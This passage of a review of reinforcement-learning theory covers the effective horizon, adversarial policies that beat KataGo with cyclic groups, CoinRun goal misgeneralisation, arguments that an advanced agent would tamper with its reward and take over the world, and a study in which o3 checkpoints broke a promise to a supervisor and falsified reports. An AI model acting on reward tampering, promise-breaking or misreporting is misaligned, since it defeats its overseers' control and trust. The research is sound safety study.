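The value of $H$ depends on the rewards and transitions, unlike $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon used in the earlier sections. It can be as small as 1 even when $\gamma=1$, the value used in most of the BRIDGE experiments.

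Consider a tree with three steps and three actions: left, middle and right. Every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and going left three times is always optimal. Only the rewards differ:

| Rewards | Value of left first, then random play | Value of middle first, then random play | $k$ | $m$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left earns 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 at steps 1, 2 and 3 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
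| Three lefts earn 1; middle first earns 0.2 and ends all rewards | 0.11 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 2.63 |
| Three lefts earn 1; middle first earns 0.75 and ends all rewards | 0.11 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

In the first tree, any episode that starts with left earns at least 0.5, and any other earns at most 0.375. One random episode per first action is therefore enough to show that left is best.

In the second tree, the small prize for middle misleads an agent that looks only one action ahead. With $k=2$, the sequence left-left leads to the reward of 1 in a third of random endings, so its average reward is 1/3, which is more than the prize of 0.2. A single try finds the reward of 1 with probability 1/3, which is too low, but at least one of two tries succeeds with probability $1-(2/3)^2=5/9$, so $m=2$ and $H=2+\log_3 2$. In the third tree, the average of 1/3 is below the prize of 0.75, so only a search through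 all three steps works reliably.

If all the rewards in the first tree came at the end, $H$ would still be 1, because GORP uses only total returns. The planning window $W$ would grow from 1 to 3, since the agent would see no reward before the last step. The main advantage of $H$ over $W$ is that it accounts for how random play can reveal distant rewards without an exhaustive search.

The gap between the number of steps GORP needs and the worst-case bound grows with the length of the episode. If the first tree were 20 steps deep with the same pattern of rewards, GORP would need 1,200 steps, while the worst-case bound would be about 35 billion. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, $H$ is at most 10.2, which guarantees that GORP succeeds within about 180 million steps, compared with a worst-case bound of about $10^{25}$. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

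### How much the correlation supports

The theorem applies to GORP, and the link to PPO and DQN is mostly a correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved bounds based on $H$ for two variants that resemble PPO and DQN more closely, but not for standard PPO or DQN.

The 155 environments are also not independent, because Breakout and Freeway each appear eight times, at different lengths. Restricting the collection to short episodes and games with few enough states may have favoured tasks that random play can solve. To test longer games, Laidlaw and colleagues ran GORP on deterministic versions of seven Atari games lasting up to 30 minutes. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three others. Nobody could compute $H$ for these games, because that requires the full table.

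The evidence on reward shaping is weaker than the paper suggests. Shaping adds small rewards for progress, such as opening a door, without changing which policy is best. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks and compared the predicted changes in learning time with the measured ones. For PPO, the correlation was 0.48 using the effective horizon and 0.20 using the planning window. For DQN, it was 0.35 using the effective horizon and 0.70 using the planning window. The effective horizon's predictions for PPO were typically off by a factor of 2.4, while predicting no change was typically off by a factor of 1.3.

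$H$ also doesn't account for generalisation, which means applying what was learned in one situation to another. In the 30-step version of Pong, GORP needed more than 80 million steps, but PPO and DQN needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to hit the ball and then reused that skill, while GORP had to work out each moment of the game separately.

Finally, whether a task counts as solved depends on the limit of 5 million steps. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) compares algorithms trained with small and large amounts of data and finds that good performance with one amount need not carry over to the other. The list of solved and unsolved tasks in BRIDGE might therefore be different at 200 million steps.

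### When outcomes are random

In a deterministic game, an agent can succeed by memorising one list of actions. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) removed this shortcut by making the BRIDGE games repeat the previous action 25% of the time, whatever the agent chose. Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function still earned at least 95% of the best return in more than half of the environments.

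GORP cannot cope with this randomness because it may never see the same state twice. The new algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network to predict the returns of random play, and then applies up to four rounds of value iteration. Its theorem uses a modified effective horizon,

$$\bar H=\min_k\Big(k+\log_A\frac{1}{\Delta_k^2}\Big),$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best after $k-1$ rounds, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With four actions, $k=1$ and a gap of 0.1, the formula gives 4.3. The number of samples in the theorem grows exponentially with $\bar H$ but not with the full length of the episode. The theorem assumes that the network predicts well on new data from the distribution it was trained on, and that errors grow by at most a fixed factor in each round.

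PPO solved 96 of the 155 randomised environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. The rank correlation between the numbers of steps needed was 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO, but only 0.48 for PPO and DQN.

This suggests that the deep algorithms succeed for reasons similar to SQIRL's. However, the correlations compare algorithms with each other, so they support the formula for $\bar H$ only indirectly. SQIRL's results also benefited from the researchers' search for the best $k$ and $m$ in each environment. Laidlaw and colleagues present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning, not as a practical replacement for PPO.

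### Good features are not enough

Turning screens into a short list of informative features, as a neural network might, does not always avoid the worst case. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved that this can fail even if a weighted sum of the features predicts every policy's Q-function to within a small error $\delta$.

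Their hard case is a binary tree with $T$ levels in which exactly one final state pays 1. They give every state a random list of $d$ numbers, scaled to length 1. When $d$ is large, such lists are almost perpendicular to each other. If the weights at each level equal the list of the one state on the path to the reward, the weighted sum is 1 for that state and almost 0 for all the others. Good weights therefore exist, but the lists are random and contain no clue about which path pays. Apart from a constant, an agent needs at least

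$$\min\big(|S|,\;2^T,\;e^{d\delta^2/16}\big)$$

episodes. With 50 levels, $\delta=0.1$ and about 55,000 features, this is about $10^{15}$. Knowing all the transitions in advance does not help, because the only unknown is where the reward is.

The small error matters, because Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy had shown in 2013 that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially in deterministic environments with an exactly linear optimal Q-function. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) showed that exact linearity is not enough once the final rewards are random. In its construction, one secret action is better than all the others. An agent could search for it by trying actions, but there are exponentially many in $d$. It could also look for clues in the rewards at the last step, but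 the chance of receiving a reward there shrinks exponentially with $T$.

Each of these theorems proves that some environment in a class is hard, not that most are, so they are compatible with the successes of PPO and DQN. The BRIDGE games have between 3 and 18 actions, far fewer than the construction of Weisz and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an effective horizon close to the full episode length for sparse-reward tasks like the tree of Du and colleagues. Acting greedily on the values of random play is optimal even on this tree, but at the first step the best action's value is higher by only $2^{-(T-1)}$. The lower bound and the effective horizon therefore both indicate that the tree is hard.

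### Two readings of the worst case

One conclusion is that worst-case theory is of little use for predicting what works in practice. In BRIDGE, the worst-case bound was typically wrong by a factor of 72 billion, and a practitioner who relied on it would never have tried deep reinforcement learning. The bound depends only on $A$ and $T$, so it is the same for an easy game and an impossible one of the same size.

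The other conclusion is that tasks solved in practice must have some structure beyond good features, because the lower bounds show that good features alone do not guarantee fast learning. BRIDGE suggests one candidate, which is that random play finds rewards often enough to rank the actions. If this is right, success should be rare when rewards are both distant and unlikely under random play, or when a small early reward makes a larger later one hard to detect.

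The second reading fits the evidence better, though identifying the structure took measurements on real games as well as the lower bounds. Pong also shows that a network can succeed despite a high effective horizon when it can reuse a skill. Steier says almost no work has explored how to find the best policy with function approximation using resources that depend on the particular task. He also warns that applying bounds for linear models to arbitrary deep-network features can create false confidence.

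The starting policy does not have to be random. Laidlaw and colleagues also computed $H$ for policies pre-trained on human play or on other game levels. Training a language model with rewards similarly depends on how often the starting model succeeds. A better starting policy can make a task easy without changing its states, actions or rewards, so a bound based only on the size of the task cannot reflect the improvement.

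## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In the environments discussed so far, the rules for transitions and rewards stayed the same while the agent learned. In a two-player game, the result also depends on the opponent, so a useful guarantee has to cover every opponent. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, has no such guarantee. It normally plays far better than the best humans, but researchers have trained an opponent that beats it in most games, even though that opponent loses to human amateurs.

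### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy $x$ and the second uses $y$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value $v$ with

$$\max_x\min_y u(x,y)=\min_y\max_x u(x,y)=v.$$

A strategy $x$ that achieves the maximum on the left is an equilibrium strategy. It earns at least $v$ on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance. In rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is 0, and the only equilibrium strategy is to choose each option with probability 1/3. A player who always chooses rock may do well against many people but loses every round to someone who always chooses paper. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average payoff falls below $v$ against the opponent that does best against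 it.

Both Go players see the whole board, so an equilibrium strategy does not have to be random. If the scoring system prevents draws, either Black or White can force a win from the empty board. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates colours therefore wins at least half of their games against any opponent.

### What self-play provably reaches

The simplest form of self-play trains each new version to beat the previous one. In rock-paper-scissors, this training cycles forever from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, so each version beats the one before it but is no less exploitable.

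Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, instead chooses the best reply to the opponent's average play so far. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages converge to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors against itself this way, starting with rock and keeping its current choice in a tie. It chooses rock once, then paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, and so on. After 100 such streaks, or 14,851 rounds, the three options make up 34.0%, 33.3% and 32.7% of its choices. But the theorem covers only the average strategy. The program's current choice is always a single option, and an opponent who knows that option can win every round.

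Convergence can also be very slow. Harold Shapiro proved in 1958 that, when the two players have $m$ and $n$ strategies, the error after $t$ rounds is at most a constant times $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds when each player has three strategies, and $2^{198}$ times as many when each has 100. A strategy in Go specifies a move for every position, so the number of strategies is vastly larger.

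KataGo learns the same way as AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then uses the network to try promising sequences of moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator explains that the network plays better with search than alone. The program uses search to play many games against itself, and the network learns to predict that stronger play.

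This training does not meet the conditions of Robinson's theorem, because the opponent is a recent version of the program, not the average of all versions, and a limited search does not find the exact best reply. A second theorem, which needs no averaging, shows that a form of Q-learning that takes the maximum over its own moves and the minimum over the opponent's converges to the correct values in games like Go. The theorem requires the algorithm to store its values in a table and try every move in every position infinitely often. Go has about $10^{172}$ positions, too many to store or visit, and KataGo uses a network instead of a table.

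There was still an informal reason to expect robustness. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that in real games such as Go, cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors become rarer as skill increases.

### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by training a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies during its own search, but it had no access to the network's weights. It first played early, weak versions, then later ones, and finally versions with more and more search.

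Training the first adversary took 20 days of computing on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers then restricted when KataGo could pass, using an algorithm that identifies territory that is safe even if its owner never plays there again. Against this version, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

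Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. It found a different weakness, which also worked without the patch. These are its results against the unpatched KataGo, with 600 visits per move for the adversary:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
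| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer. An equilibrium strategy would limit any opponent to a 50% win rate when the players alternate colours, so KataGo is far from equilibrium at every search level in the table.

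More search helps. The researchers examined ten positions in which KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits, and in eight of them it found a winning move with 500,000 visits. KataGo would play perfectly with unlimited search, but this is another asymptotic guarantee. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

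The adversary is a poor player in general. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats human amateurs, who in turn beat the adversary.

### The cyclic group

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. These empty points are the group's liberties.

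The adversary first builds a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, called a cyclic group. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game, it began setting up the small group at move 20 and started the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved its stones until move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. Typically, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

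People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest on the server. Pelrine won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. For comparison, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a July 2026 match after receiving a two-stone head start.

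The weakness extends beyond KataGo. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although it had never trained against either. Other people have used the trick by hand to beat both programs, as well as Sai and FineArt.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with cyclic groups, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits.

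Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each:

- **Added positions.** This is the developers' own defence, in later versions of KataGo.
- **Repeated adversarial training.** In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18% of its games, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.
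- **A different network.** The researchers trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it just short of superhuman.

The last column gives the adversary's total training compute as a share of its opponent's:

| Defence | New adversary's method | Visits per move for the defended program | Adversary's win rate | Compute |
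|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring around a very small group | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | long ring, many stones close to capture | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
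| Vision transformer | ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is high because the transformer's training was short. Adapting the original adversary to the transformer took less computation than training the transformer did.

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, and one of the new ones rarely won when KataGo searched more. But this version was weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original network. Amateurs can almost always counter each attack in the table, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is in danger.

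A later attempt combines convolutional and transformer layers. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that this reduced the average probability of a successful cyclic attack from 70.4% to 23.9%. However, the attacks came from the existing cyclic adversary, and the added positions had also worked well against that adversary until it was trained further. The paper leaves other adversaries to future research.

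KataGo has since moved towards transformers. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training them, and the first major transformer network followed later that year. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new network misreads complicated fights less often, but gives no results for cyclic groups. The new network may also be vulnerable, since the earlier vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

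### Why no certificate applied

Certificates for reinforcement-learning agents do exist. Two methods from 2021, policy smoothing and CROP, extend randomized smoothing from single predictions to sequences of actions. In policy smoothing, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to everything it observes. Suppose it then reaches some target score with probability $p$. An attacker may alter the observations during an episode, as long as the total change has an $\ell_2$ size of at most $B$. The agent still reaches the target with probability at least

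$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big).$$

With $p=0.95$ and $\sigma=B=0.5$, this is 74%. CROP can also certify that the agent's action in a particular state stays the same when the observation changes slightly.

Such certificates work well for a robot with a noisy camera but poorly for Go. If the input marks each stone with a 1, moving one stone changes at least two entries by 1, so $B$ is at least 1.41. The guarantee in the example then falls to 12%.

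The cyclic attack also doesn't alter KataGo's observations, so $B=0$ and a certificate of this kind would remain valid throughout the attack. But the opponent is part of the environment, and $p$ applies only to the environment used to measure it. A 95% success rate against ordinary opponents doesn't guarantee any level of success against an adversary that uses legal moves to reach unfamiliar positions.

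A useful certificate for Go would need to put an upper limit on exploitability, whereas a trained adversary provides only a lower limit. Exploitability can be computed exactly for some small games, but not for Go. Proofs about narrower properties are possible. For example, the restriction on passing rules out any loss through a premature pass, but the next adversary won in another way.

### Three possible causes

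One possible cause is too little training. More ordinary self-play alone is unlikely to be enough, because KataGo had already trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor when Wang and colleagues attacked it. The May 2024 version had almost twice as much training as that one, including 17 months with added cyclic positions, and it still lost most games to a new adversary. The case for more adversarial training is stronger, because defending against each fixed attack took little computing, and Wang and colleagues found that new attacks needed more computing to reach the same win rate. They think it plausible that much more of this training could make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computing.

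Another possibility is that the network generalises badly. Wu suggests that it evaluates a group by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. On a large ring, this information could go round repeatedly, so that the network counts the same liberties several times. The network might also count too many eyes, which are empty points enclosed by a group. According to a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero, groups with two or more eyes are almost always safe in the training data, whatever surrounds them, so a network that wrongly counts a second eye would confidently predict that the group is safe.

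Wang and colleagues' experiments support the idea that the ring itself causes the error. When they changed the colour of one stone to break a ring, without affecting which side was winning or the best move, many versions of KataGo evaluated the new board very differently. The largest differences inside the network were in a few parts of one layer, and training on cyclic positions had changed the same parts. The transformer also lost, so convolutional layers are not the sole cause. Poor generalisation also explains why a version trained on one kind of ring failed on another that people find equally easy.

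The third possibility is that self-play rarely reaches these positions and gives misleading results when it does. Large rings are unusual in normal games, and in self-play both sides share the same weakness, so neither exploits the other's mistake. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) gives direct evidence of this mechanism in AlphaZero-style training. It compares self-play games with an oracle that gives the correct result of each position. Some players won from losing positions because their opponents failed to take advantage, and the network then learned from the wrong result. By the paper's own account, its experiments do not fully isolate the cause.

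Results from Wang and colleagues' first adversary also suggest that the training data matter more than any basic limit of neural networks. Near the end of games, the adversary's network predicted the final score with a mean squared error of 3, while KataGo's error was almost 50,000. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, since all the vulnerable programs use it. But a lack of experience cannot be the whole explanation, because KataGo still lost to new kinds of ring after nine rounds of training against adversaries that used rings.

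Self-play therefore probably created the weakness, and poor generalisation makes it hard to remove. One test would be to train a Go program by a method designed to approach equilibrium. DeepNash, a Google DeepMind program, used such a method for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Other such methods train a program against a large population of different opponents. If a strong Go program trained in one of these ways still lost to cyclic attacks, ordinary self-play could not be the only cause of the weakness.

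## CoinRun: what reward-optimality says about a trained agent's aims

KataGo lost when an opponent steered the game into positions that self-play rarely produces. An agent can also fail without an opponent, if an object that was always in one place during training is somewhere else afterwards. The best-known demonstration uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The result also matters for the dispute over whether an advanced AI trained on rewards would pursue the reward itself.

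### An agent that runs past the coin

Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left and must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character takes the coin, dies or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

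In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. The coin always stood at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to reach something other than what earned the reward.

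An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a policy that picked at random among moves to the right. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

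When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin when it was moved, and raising that share helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

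Varying the goal's position during training helped less in a maze. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner. The agents still relied on the location unless the region was quite large.

In CoinRun, PPO's value network learned to respond to the wall at the end of the level and its policy learned to move right, although only the coin had ever earned a reward. Across 950 images, the value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and walked through it every time, even though its value estimates were highest just before the wall.

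Other versions of the experiment gave similar results:

- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent earned rewards only for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. They calculate how probable the path is if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over possible rewards, and how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low test reward and a path that is more probable under the first explanation. In a small grid world, the method gave a policy that kept returning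 to the goal's old position a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for one that wandered at random away from a memorised route. The calculation is impractical for CoinRun, so they diagnose goal misgeneralisation there from the agent's behaviour.

### Many policies, one reward

The CoinRun result does not contradict any convergence theorem. The theorems for PPO described earlier do not guarantee that it finds the best policy, but even an agent that was optimal on the training levels could have run past the coin once it was moved. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with two reward functions, $R$, which is 1 when the agent first touches the coin, and $R'$, which is 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end. On the training levels $R=R'$, so the same policies are optimal for both. Once the coin moves, the two rewards favour different policies.

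A corridor of five squares shows how many policies a training reward can leave open. The agent starts in the middle and moves left or right, and in training the coin is always at the right end. A state consists of the agent's position and the coin's position. If the coin is moved to the left end, the agent can stand on four squares before reaching it, and a policy must choose left or right on each, which gives $2^4=16$ possibilities. All sixteen are compatible with perfect play in training, because states with the coin at the left end never occur there. Only four of them lead the agent from the middle to the moved coin.

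The exploration condition in Watkins and Dayan's Q-learning theorem leaves the same gap. The condition can hold if the states are those of the training levels, but the theorem then guarantees correct values only for those states. If the states also include ones with a moved coin, the condition fails and the theorem guarantees nothing. A table would keep its initial values for the unvisited states, whereas a neural network generalises from states it has seen, in a way the convergence theorems do not determine. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour goals that are simpler to recognise or that come up more often than the intended one.

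If the coin is moved in 2% of training levels, always running right is no longer optimal, but it loses reward in at most that 2%. This small incentive had a large effect in CoinRun. In the maze, the agent kept going to the corner after that had stopped being the best policy. A difference in reward can therefore lead training to change the agent, but does not guarantee that it will.

Information from outside the training levels can also help. Armstrong and colleagues gave a proprietary algorithm images from 50 test levels, without any rewards. It produced two candidate reward functions, one matching the coin and the other the right-hand end. A person could choose between them from one example of each. After further training on the coin reward, the agent got the moved coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent trained on the average of both candidates got it in 65.4%. Some of the gain may come from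 practice on levels with moved coins, which the standard agent never had. But the retrained agent also turned back from the wall to fetch the coin, which extra practice at dodging monsters would not explain.

### The case that a capable agent would seek reward

The CoinRun agent received no rewards in the test levels and had stopped learning, so it could not find out which reward was the real one. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an idealised agent that keeps learning and plans ahead would have an incentive to take control of its own reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) had already analysed such problems with causal diagrams.

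In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a program passes the number to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses explain all the agent's past rewards equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera records.

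A capable agent could test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would follow the paper. From then on, the plan with the highest expected reward would be to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone from ever interfering, which in the extreme means taking over the world. Cohen lists five assumptions behind this conclusion, and each can fail:

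| Assumption | Example of how it can fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | a narrow task that a fixed routine can handle |
| It plans rationally and understands the value of information | an agent designed to plan differently, such as one of Cohen's own |
| It has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis | a chess program, for which "winning earns reward" is far simpler than a theory about computers and people |
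| Testing the hypotheses is cheap | an agent with very few possible actions |
| Some available actions would give it control | an agent sealed in with its operator that values only the reward it gets before the operator leaves |

The argument's strength is that a better reward function doesn't solve the problem, because even a perfect measure of how good the world is has to reach the agent through some physical channel. Its weak point is the assumption, which comes before the other five, that the agent chooses its actions to maximise predicted reward. No convergence theorem shows that training a neural network produces such an agent.

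### Turner's objection

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* rejects that assumption for policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing it without reward. The essay argues that training will probably not produce agents whose main aim is reward.

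Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processing that led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it will use its existing aims to judge whether to press it, and pressing the button does not put any rubbish in the bin. Training that selects for reward also selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level in CoinRun.

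Turner accepts that convergence theorems would lead to a different conclusion if their conditions held. An agent that tried everything would eventually press its own button, learn how much reward that gives and keep pressing it. But a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply, "even in spirit".

Policy gradients estimated from samples also leave out the rewards for actions the agent never tries. If the robot has a one-in-a-trillion chance of pressing the button at each step, there is a 99.9% chance that it will never press it in a billion steps of training, in which case the reward for pressing has no effect on its weights.

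### Replies from both sides

In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano argues that training would tend to favour reward-seeking in systems that understand the world well. Such a system tends to score higher by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by just trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should select for reward-seeking over time. Incomplete exploration prevents this only if reward and task completion agree perfectly in practice, which Christiano calls an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gives the example of human raters. A system can almost always do slightly better by working out what the raters will score highly, so it encounters small differences between reward and task throughout training, without having to discover a reward button.

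Steve Byrnes replies that an agent may come to value the task early on, while task and reward still coincide. If it then becomes capable enough to understand its own training, it may avoid experiences that would change what it values. Details of the training algorithm may also favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

Turner also points out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans do not mainly aim to maximise it. Cohen answers in the interview that evolution is slow and learns only from real lives, whereas better algorithms will discard low-reward policies faster and can also train on imagined situations. Evolution had no chance to prepare people for sperm banks, for example, but a learner with a good model of the world could practise for such new situations in advance.

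Imagined experience weakens the objection about exploration, since an agent could learn what its button does without pressing it. But it leaves the reward ambiguous, because a CoinRun agent that imagined a coin in the middle of a level would still have to guess whether the coin or the wall earns the reward. Cohen's argument therefore depends on an agent that runs real experiments.

The CoinRun experiments partly support both sides. The large effect of moving 2% of the coins fits Christiano's view that small differences in reward matter. The maze agent's tendency to go to the corner fits Turner's view that habits formed early can outlast the reasons for them.

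### What the theorems can settle

| Claim | What settles it |
|---|---|
| An agent with the best possible training reward will seek the same thing in new situations | Logic: the corridor is a counterexample |
| A tabular Q-learner that keeps trying every action in every state, including its own reward button, ends up favouring the button if that pays most | The Q-learning theorem proves it, given the theorem's other conditions |
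| An agent that maximises predicted reward and meets Cohen's assumptions will tamper with its reward | The argument supports it, but whether a trained system is such an agent is a question of fact |
| A trained neural network will follow the reward when reward and task come apart | Experiments only |
| More reinforcement learning makes this more likely | Experiments only |

Even where the Q-learning theorem applies, it is only about which action has the highest value in the table, not whether the program has an aim.

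### Do language models follow the grader?

During reinforcement learning, a language model's reward usually comes from a grader, an automatic process that scores its answers. In most training examples, the grader rewards what the developers intended, so a model that tries to get a high score behaves exactly like one that tries to do what the developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what models believe about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another, while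 the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whether the model follows the grader's preference or the users'.

Naming both the grader and the users matters because a model told only what the grader wants might assume that users want the same thing. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because models can recognise such a prompt as a test.

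They checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

They then examined saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed this:

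| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 trials. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the large change is the fall to 9% when it believed the grader rewards honesty. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

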